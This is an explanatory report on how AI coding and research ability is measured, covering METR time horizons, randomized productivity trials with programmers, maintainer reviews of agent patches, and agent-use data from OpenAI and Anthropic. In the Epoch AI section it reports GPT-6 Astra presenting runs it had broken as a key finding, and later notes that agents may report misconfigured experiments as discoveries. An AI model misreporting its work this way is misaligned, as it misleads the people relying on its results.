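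These tasks don't yield a doubling time, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no natural unit and METR had only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, told MIT Technology Review that they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

Models may be improving quickly at judgement from a lower starting point, or they may be improving at it much more slowly than at programming. METR's results fit either possibility. However, the 40-hour horizon doesn't measure research ability in general, since the same generation of models couldn't design an evaluation that METR wanted to use.

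### Other kinds of work

METR's study of other domains found similar exponential growth in time horizons but very different levels, with horizons for computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, computer use is about two years behind programming. This estimate depends on both growing equally fast. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

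The results are similar for WeirdML, the set of unusual machine learning problems on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. In one task, the model gets 1,000 samples of 512 points each. Some of the points in each sample form a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns to recognise the shape. The benchmark's creator calculated horizons for ten models in *WeirdML Time Horizons*.

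| Model | WeirdML horizon | 95% range | METR horizon | WeirdML ÷ METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24 min | 4–51 min | 3.5 min | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 h | 8.6–24.1 h | 3 h 34 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.7 h | 21.6–62.4 h | About 12 h | 3 |

The WeirdML horizon doubled every 4.8 months (range 3.8 to 5.8). METR's horizon grew faster over the same period, which narrowed the gap between the two benchmarks. WeirdML shows no sudden change of pace in 2024, but only a couple of its ten models came out before then, so a change would have been hard to detect.

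WeirdML's creator couldn't afford to time people on the tasks, and instead asked four language models to guess how long a typical AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores on 17 tasks. The guesses sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator also estimated times for three tasks before seeing the models' guesses, and the creator's estimates were a third to an eighth as long.

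Adjusting all the times to match the creator's estimates shortens the horizons by a factor of about three to eight, which brings them close to METR's. The doubling time changes much less, from 4.8 to 5.7 months. The agreement on growth only modestly supports METR's trend, because the guesses seemed to have a bias that increased with task length, which would distort the doubling time too.

WeirdML also shows how tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for a model. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when the creator required a score of at least 90% than when 25% or 50% was enough, which means it did worse on the high-score targets even when the guessed human time was the same. The creator suggests that a person may need hours to reach a low score because it takes a lot of routine code, which a model writes easily, and may need just as long to reach a high score because it depends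 on one clever idea.

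## Experiments that timed programmers with and without AI

A time horizon compares a model working alone with a person working alone, but most programmers in 2025 worked with a model. Experiments that time programmers with and without AI measure uplift, the change in a person's speed or output caused by having an AI tool.

Comparing jobs done with AI to jobs done without it can mislead, because programmers choose when to use it. If they use AI for routine jobs that take an hour either way, and do four-hour jobs by hand, the AI jobs will look four times as fast even if the tool saved no time. A randomised trial avoids this bias by letting chance decide which programmers get the tool, or which jobs they may use it on. The two groups then differ otherwise only by luck, though those differences can still be considerable when the groups are small.

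### A web server in 71 minutes

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that ended in June 2022, right before GitHub opened Copilot to all programmers. The researchers hired 95 freelancers online and gave 45 of them Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server, a program that reads a request for a file and returns either the file or an error code. It didn't have to handle real network traffic, and participants could see the 12 tests it had to pass. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

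Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The paper describes this as "55.8% faster", but finishing in 44% of the time means working 2.3 times as fast. The four people who took more than five hours were all in the group without Copilot, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusion.

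The trial is good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but the task suited it unusually well. The program was small, started almost from nothing and came with tests. The models had also probably seen many similar servers in training, as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper cites another trial with a set task, by Paradis and colleagues, that found a speed-up of only 21%. Three of the four people who ran the Copilot trial worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

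### More pull requests at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) studied programmers doing their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company each gave a random subset of their developers a code-completion assistant. Among the 4,867 developers, those who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks, counted as pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

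These results are better evidence about paid work than results from a toy server, but a pull request isn't a fixed amount of work. If a programmer with AI splits a feature into three pull requests instead of two, the count rises by 50% and the company gets the same feature. Becker and colleagues raise this objection to several field studies, which had found gains of 14–51% in pull requests, code changes or lines of code. The 26% could therefore be too high, and nobody can tell by how much from the counts alone, but this doesn't show that the gains were illusory.

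### Sixteen experts, 19% slower

Becker and colleagues designed METR's trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on large open-source projects between February and June 2025. The programmers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each programmer listed jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long they spent on each job, including time spent on changes the project's reviewers asked for. They had defined the jobs before the coin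 flip, so nobody could improve the result by splitting the work into smaller pieces afterwards.

In one job, a tool that split text into sentences was counting each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The programmer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the programmer to work without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as

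change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so −50% would mean that jobs took half as long. Over 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, they found +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' forecasts, and the lower figure allows for that.

The interval barely excludes zero, and it applies only to this kind of programmer and project. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what similar trials might find if the effect of AI varied between studies as much as effects do in medicine and economics. The 95% range runs from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. On this analysis, large speed-ups elsewhere would not have been surprising, even with the same models.

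### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI, so a job that would take 100 minutes by hand took 119. For that to be a 20% saving, the job would have had to take 149 minutes by hand. Outside forecasters were further off, with machine learning experts predicting a saving of 38% and economists 39%.

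The programmers were reasonably good at estimating how long a job would take. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without. But they got the effect of AI backwards. Each programmer did a given job only once, so they never saw how long the same job took both with and without AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem quicker.

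People sometimes underestimate the tools. Participants in the Copilot trial guessed, on average, that it raised productivity by 35%, but those who used it finished in 44% of the time the others took, a productivity gain of about 126%. The group without Copilot, which had only watched a one-minute video about it, gave the same average guess as the group that used it, so both guesses may have come mostly from what people expected of such a tool.

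Surveys of how much AI speeds up work are hard to interpret. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller gain in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times. For March 2025, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, although METR's trial from the same period found that AI slowed experts down. These results could both be true, because the survey covered different people doing different work. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind (METR, 2026).

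### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed 84 hours of them. With AI allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

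The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five. One was the programmers' familiarity with the code. They slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, and said that their experience left little for AI to add. The models also lacked knowledge that the projects' regular contributors had never written down, struggled in large codebases, and were often unreliable.

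The projects' strict quality standards made this worse. In preliminary tests, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of such jobs right but left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A programmer who takes over has to understand the agent's code before finishing it.

Even so, none of these problems should have made the programmers slower, because they were free to ignore the tools. They must have used AI on jobs where it slowed them down. Over-optimism, another of the five explanations, explains this well, since someone who thinks a tool saves 20% of their time has no reason to stop using it. Some participants said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment, but those who reported normal use slowed down by a similar amount.

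Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Programmers who already knew Cursor slowed down by a similar amount, and participants did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. Most participants used the best models available at the time, so the result applies to the leading tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues thought faster or more reliable models could speed up the same people on the same projects. They also warned that 16 programmers are too few to test each explanation properly.

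### How a model with a one-hour horizon can slow people down

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, which seems hard to square with METR's trial. But success half the time saves effort only if failures are cheap. Suppose a job takes t minutes by hand, and trying it with AI costs c minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the programmer starts again by hand. The expected time is

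c + (1 − p) × t

which is less than t only when c is less than p × t. For a 60-minute job and a 50% chance of success, trying AI saves time if it costs less than 30 minutes.

METR's one-hour horizon, however, refers to tasks that take an hour for someone new to the code. METR's test on real repairs suggested that a maintainer might need only 3 to 12 minutes for such a task, so trying AI would have to take less than 1.5 to 6 minutes to save time. By the same ratio, a two-hour job in the trial might have taken a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, and a model with a one-hour horizon would rarely complete a job that long on its own.

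These figures are rough, and the formula leaves out failures that still contain useful code and mistakes that the programmer misses but a reviewer finds. Still, it shows that the two results can both be right. METR's automatic scoring counted tasks that agents completed from written instructions, while its trial counted everything an expert had to do before other experts would accept the work.

### Programmers who wouldn't work without AI

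METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The programmers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, and a coin flip again determined whether they could use AI on each one. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives the estimates from this trial alongside the first trial's result.

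| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If the estimates are taken at face value, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it in the earlier study and 82 in the new one for the programmers who returned. But both new confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some turned down the study for that reason. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some jobs from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

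Suppose a programmer has 100 jobs of equal length. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30. The average saving is 18.5%, but if the programmer keeps the 30 out of the trial, METR measures 5%. The actual bias was probably smaller, because only a minority of programmers withheld such jobs, and they didn't withhold all of them. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people further.

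Programmers could also abandon jobs after the coin flip, and one completed none of the jobs assigned to be done without AI. Others said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they had AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

Agents had also made it harder to say how long a job took. A programmer might spend 15 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and do something else for the 45 minutes the agent worked. That job could count as 15 minutes or as an hour. Some participants told METR that such times were difficult to report, though METR considered this less serious than the missing jobs.

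*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* examined how much selection could have changed the result. METR's data show an overall speed-up of about 6%, and this reanalysis gets 20% with assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. Neither estimate includes data on people who refused to take part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed programmers up materially. That conclusion is probably right, but it depends more on what participants said and on the likely direction of the bias than on the estimates.

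### One task, two models

In a pilot published on 30 November 2026, METR avoided these problems by giving everyone AI. Participants all worked on the same task and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, which is a program that gives an existing model further training. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

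Participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't hold back a favourite job. The timing included only active human work, so running agents in the background didn't distort it. The two models came out about four months apart, so 1.8 times is a large gain. But the result applies to a single task whose success a program can measure, and METR published it as a preliminary research note.

The figure also doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled a person's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as without AI, but only about 1.4 times as fast if Opus 4.6 cut their speed by a fifth. Reaching the same result in 55% of the time also doesn't mean achieving 1.8 times as much in a full day, because the easiest improvements to a script usually come first.

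An unplanned comparison of models in ordinary work found a much smaller effect. A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and developers using it in Claude Code mostly went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) describes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, which found that the rate at which projects accepted these developers' work barely changed. This was not a randomised trial, and Opus 4.8 was newer than the model in METR's pilot. The speed of code review may also have limited how much work projects accepted, in which case a better model would have made little difference to the rate.

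### Work the trials didn't time

The trials are least informative about beginners using agents. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more in the Copilot trial, although this could easily be chance. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) describes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which Copilot made beginners 52% faster and advanced programmers 40% faster. Those results are for a tool that suggests code as people type. An agent can do much more of the work that a beginner can't do, but a beginner is also less likely to notice when the agent does it badly.

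The times also don't show what happens to the code later. Peng and colleagues stopped the clock when the server passed its tests, and METR stopped it after review, so neither result includes time someone might later spend working out what the AI wrote. METR's programmers produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. Some of the extra lines may have been useful tests, but someone has to maintain all of them. The trials were also too short to show whether people lose skills by delegating to AI, or get much better at delegating after a year.

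Programmers also use AI for jobs that nobody would have done by hand. Suppose a programmer fixes ten bugs in a 40-hour week, at four hours each. With AI, each fix takes 3.2 hours, which leaves eight hours to build four data dashboards. Each dashboard takes two hours with AI but would have taken 20 without it. AI makes the programmer 1.25 times as fast at fixing bugs. The whole week's output would have taken 120 hours by hand, so the speed-up on the new mix of work is threefold. If a dashboard is worth as much as a bug fix, the week's work is worth 1.4 times as much as before.

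METR calls these three measures uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and warns that they can differ substantially. A trial in which programmers list the jobs they would do anyway comes closest to measuring uplift on old tasks. Someone who builds the dashboards could honestly report being three times as fast, even if timing the bug fixes would show a saving of only 20%.

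## Tests on real work and records of what people delegate

A timed trial can show that AI makes a programmer faster, but it doesn't measure how much of the work a model could do alone to the standard a project or employer expects. Measuring that requires someone who applies the standard for a living to review what models produce without help.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail the review

In March 2026, METR published a study of how maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, judge agents' code. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each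 patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already accepted all of them. Reviewers evidently disagree with one another, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate thus gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Across five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores.

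Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem, some broke other parts of the project, and others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The faults became less serious over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Opus 4 hardly improved on 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, yet on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, the only fault in Opus 4's patch was poor code quality. Maintainers care about code quality because they have to work with the code for years, though someone fixing a script for their own use might not.

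The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't present the result as a limit on what models can do. Other conditions favored the agents. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and the human fixes for these tasks change only about 17 lines on average. The newest model in the study is more than a year old.

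Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. But when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The test scores clearly overstated how much usable work these models did, but it is much harder to tell whether they also overstated how fast the models were improving.

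### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

Epoch AI applied an employer's standard to a wider range of work. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on the group's own work, and none met its standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores.

The group had run an earlier round in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

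Epoch AI graded the output against a rubric listing what it would expect of a human employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

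A model can score 65% on a rubric and still almost never complete a whole task. Suppose a task has ten essential requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time. If the requirements are independent, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 90% for each requirement, it meets all ten 35% of the time, and at 99%, it meets all ten 90% of the time. Rubric scores could therefore climb for a year without making any task safe to delegate, and then a few more points could make several tasks safe at once.

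The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader skimming the write-up could easily have believed this, because the experiment ran to the end and produced numbers.

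Fable 5.1 made a different kind of mistake when designing a chart. It had many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from, but crammed in so much information that nothing came across clearly. An Epoch AI designer produced a clean, simple chart for the same task.

Epoch AI left a basic charting exercise out of the final set of tasks because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. This makes the headline result a little less informative than it sounds, because if Epoch AI drops each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The number of tasks it has to drop each year may be a better measure, and so far Hong and colleagues mention only one such task.

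### What Codex users ask for

People delegate plenty of work to models that would fail Epoch AI's standard. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) analyses recorded requests to Codex, the company's coding agent, which shares its name with a 2021 model. The data come from a random sample of 0.1% of individual users. By May 2026, 80.6% of them had asked Codex for at least one job that would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 70.2% for one that would take more than an hour. Requests for work that would take a person over eight hours had been rare in December 2025, but by May 25.6% of the sampled users had made at least one.

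A language model read the transcripts and estimated how long each job would have taken a person, but nobody was timed doing the work. OpenAI advises readers to treat the estimates as directional rather than exact. Errors don't cancel out in this measure, because a single overestimated request is enough to put a user above the threshold.

The measure also rises when people use the agent more. Suppose one request in 200 is for a job of more than an hour. Someone who makes 100 requests has a 39% chance of making at least one such request, and someone who makes 200 has a 63% chance, even though the mix of work is the same. This probably explains some of the growth since December. The rest shows a real change in what people were willing to try, but a request for eight hours of work isn't evidence that the agent completed it.

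The study is more convincing on when the habit changed. Until August 2025, the average OpenAI employee used less than 10% of their tokens on Codex and the rest on ChatGPT. By December, the average engineer at the company had moved most of their use to Codex. Willison and Karpathy changed their habits in the same few weeks, and Willison did so with a rival company's agent. OpenAI's engineers had an obvious reason to use their employer's product, but they had the same reason in August. (Agents use far more tokens than chat does, which inflates Codex's share, though that was also true in August.)

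Codex spread even faster among people who aren't developers. The number of individual users in this group grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, from a small base. Inside OpenAI, over a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. Before Codex, they would have needed a programmer for this work, and most of them presumably went without for small jobs.

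### Success on delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) also tracks whether the company's agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. Another AI agent classified each task by its outcome and by how long it would take a human. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths, but people still steered the agents a lot. Over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

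A second report with the same main title, published on 18 November, counts the tasks that agents completed without intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimates.

| Human time for the task | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Over seven months, the success rate doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other. But by October, researchers were also delegating a different mix of tasks. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and never improve. If 26% of the delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn which tasks suit an agent and the routine share rises to 72%, the overall rate rises to 46%.

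A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, and the mix may even have moved the other way. The September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over the year. METR's measurements, which don't depend on what OpenAI's staff choose to delegate, also show strong improvement in 2026. Most of the rise is therefore probably real, though we can't calculate the exact size of the improvement from these figures.

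Agents' success varied widely between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Agents are supposed to be strongest at programming, but serving code has to be fast as well as correct, and it sits inside a large private system full of things that the staff know but never wrote down. METR's experienced programmers had complained a year and a half earlier that models lacked this kind of unwritten knowledge.

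In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October figures don't contradict this, but they show that a system that can do some tasks of this kind may not do them reliably. Without help, agents completed about a third of the delegated tasks that would take a person half a day to a day, so a manager who had to rescue or redo the rest would still be supervising quite closely.

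### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

Use grew faster than the success rates. In mid-August, the research organisation ran 3.1 agent-days (eight hours of agent work each) for every day of human work. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-days per researcher per day. The median researcher's use, valued at OpenAI's prices for outside customers, rose from just over $600 a day to $2,400. None of these figures measures output, because six hours of failed agent work adds as much runtime as six hours of successful work.

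Use is also very uneven. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few people at OpenAI seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users' bills reached $23,000 a day, nearly ten times the November report's median. By October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at the busiest point of an average day, which suggests the hesitant majority was catching up.

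In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, so the answer mostly measures enthusiasm. In interviews, staff still complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement. They looked at a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, though, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

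Other signs in the September report are easier to connect to work that people stopped doing. Several teams had held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that made up the difference. Finding out why an experiment crashed is the kind of task that could become trivial without anyone writing about it.

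### The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads

Anthropic's index measures the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a fault in a data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The index weights each task by the human working time it represents, so a two-day task counts 16 times as much as a one-hour task.

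Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this index, which is a weakness in a measure of Claude's own contribution. The cut-off at "most of a task" can also make gradual change look sudden. If Claude's typical share of a task rose from 45% to 55%, a lot of work would cross the cut-off, although Claude was doing only slightly more of it. The 26% also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic's index describes how the company divides work between Claude and the people supervising it, while OpenAI's figure is a success rate.

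### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

A few days after OpenAI's November report, Naam used it to argue that forecasters had been reading the benchmark trends far too literally. He estimated 80% time horizons on real work from OpenAI's data and from similar data Google had published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He then compared these with 80% horizons from ECI scores converted into METR horizons and from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. The table shows how many times longer the benchmark-based horizons were.

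| Source of the benchmark-based horizon | Compared with OpenAI's records | Compared with Google's records |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, for the same models | 33 times | 41 times |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI conversion, for the best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

The conversion gives 26.7 hours for the best model, so the ratios in the bottom row imply a real-work horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A researcher who wanted an agent to succeed four times in five without help had to give it a task that a person could do in about ten minutes.

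Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks with answers a program can check, while real work is messy, even in computer science. METR's judgement tasks and Epoch AI's test both support this explanation. He also claims that the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon, which rose much more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

### How much of the gap is real

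Critics replied that the ECI might be the wrong measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the companies in Naam's data, and that some of the delegated tasks might be impossible. All three replies have some merit, but they explain very different amounts of the gap.

The ECI conversion matters most for the largest ratios. If its 26.7 hours are replaced with the 7 to 10 hours that METR's results suggest, the ratio for OpenAI falls from 133 to between 35 and 50, close to the 33 that Naam gets for matched models. The choice of benchmarks within the index matters less. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. If five points still correspond to one doubling of the horizon, that difference changes the horizon by a factor of 2.3. With a better conversion, the gap would therefore still be at least tenfold.

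Differences between companies explain even less. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 points on the ECI. Mantell and Stewart report that in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on the index, three points ahead of Google's best model. Naam's ratios also imply similar real-work horizons for OpenAI and Google. Anthropic could have better unreleased models or use its agents more skilfully, but it would need an enormous lead to explain the gap. Naam fairly complains that outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data and had METR redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment of the company.

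The existence of impossible tasks is a much stronger reply. People ask agents to fix bugs that don't exist, to use files they have no permission to open, and to test ideas that turn out to be wrong. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours on possible tasks, and its success rate declines with task length at the slope of 0.6 used in the earlier examples. The next table shows how its measured horizons change as the share of impossible tasks rises.

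| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 97 minutes |
| 10% | 6.2 hours | 43 minutes |
| 15% | 5.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| 20% | 4.4 hours | None |

Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon, which Naam used, much more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon shrinks to a fifth of its length while its 50% horizon shrinks by only a third. If 20% are impossible, the agent would have to complete all the others, however long, so it has no 80% horizon.

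The gap is smaller at 50% success. For a rough estimate, assume that every task in each of OpenAI's bands took the band's geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and draw the kind of curve METR uses through the two success rates. This gives a 50% horizon for October of about 2.2 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks was about 40 hours, some 18 times as long. Impossible tasks are probably not the main reason for a gap that large.

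The same calculation gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for March, so it doubled roughly every five months. That is about the average pace of METR's horizon since 2022, though slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. This agrees with Naam's finding of slow growth at 80%, but an agent that was improving quickly would show the same pattern if a constant share of its tasks were impossible. Naam's claim that the gap between the two horizons is widening is the weakest part of his case, because the 80% figures are little more than guesses based on only two bands, neither shorter than two hours.

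Both figures could also be right if they describe people with different knowledge of the code. METR's times are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its test on real repairs. OpenAI describes its bands only as the time a human would take. If its classifier estimated times for an OpenAI researcher who already knows the system, a 12-minute task might take a newcomer between one and three and a half hours. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to between two- and sevenfold.

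OpenAI's November rates also count a task as a failure if a person stepped in at any point, whether to spend ten seconds answering the agent's question or an afternoon rescuing a botched experiment. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, so nobody needs to step in, but a request at work is often a single vague sentence. Counting the tasks that succeeded with help would at least double the success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks, based on September's figures.

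One bias works in Naam's favour. Researchers who have used agents for months know roughly what the agents can do, and mostly don't delegate tasks they expect to fail. If OpenAI had given its agents a random sample of all its research work, the success rates would probably have been lower than the published ones. People also fail at impossible tasks, but a good employee says so after half an hour, whereas an agent may report a misconfigured experiment as a discovery.

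Naam is probably right that nobody should take a 40-hour time horizon to mean that an agent can be left alone with a week's worth of work. But his ratios vary too much to use as a conversion factor, since reasonable choices about the success level and whose time to count move the gap from over a hundredfold to less than tenfold. OpenAI could easily narrow that range by giving its researchers a random sample of the tasks that agents failed and timing them. Some of those tasks would turn out to be impossible, and the times for the rest would show how much working time a human hour in its records actually represents.

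## How earlier forecasts turned out

Naam complained that forecasters had read benchmark trends too literally. Enough of their forecasts have now reached their target dates to check how accurate they were. A forecast is worth scoring only if it gives a quantity and a date before anyone knows the result, and few do.

METR extrapolated its own trend when it announced the time horizon in March 2025. AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April and graded its first year's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025 in a public survey, and Epoch AI later analysed the results. Greenblatt and Cotra both forecast METR's horizons. The one sceptic is Andrej Karpathy, who said on a podcast in October 2025 that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). The oldest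 forecast is from Google engineer Jaana Dogan, who described in 2026 what she had expected in 2023.

In the table, "too slow" means models improved faster than forecast. The 40-hour horizon is METR's November 2026 estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogan | 2023 | Models that handle entire codebases are five years away | They could by 2025, in her view | Too slow |
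| 421 survey respondents | Around the end of 2024 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 (median) | 80.9% | Too fast |
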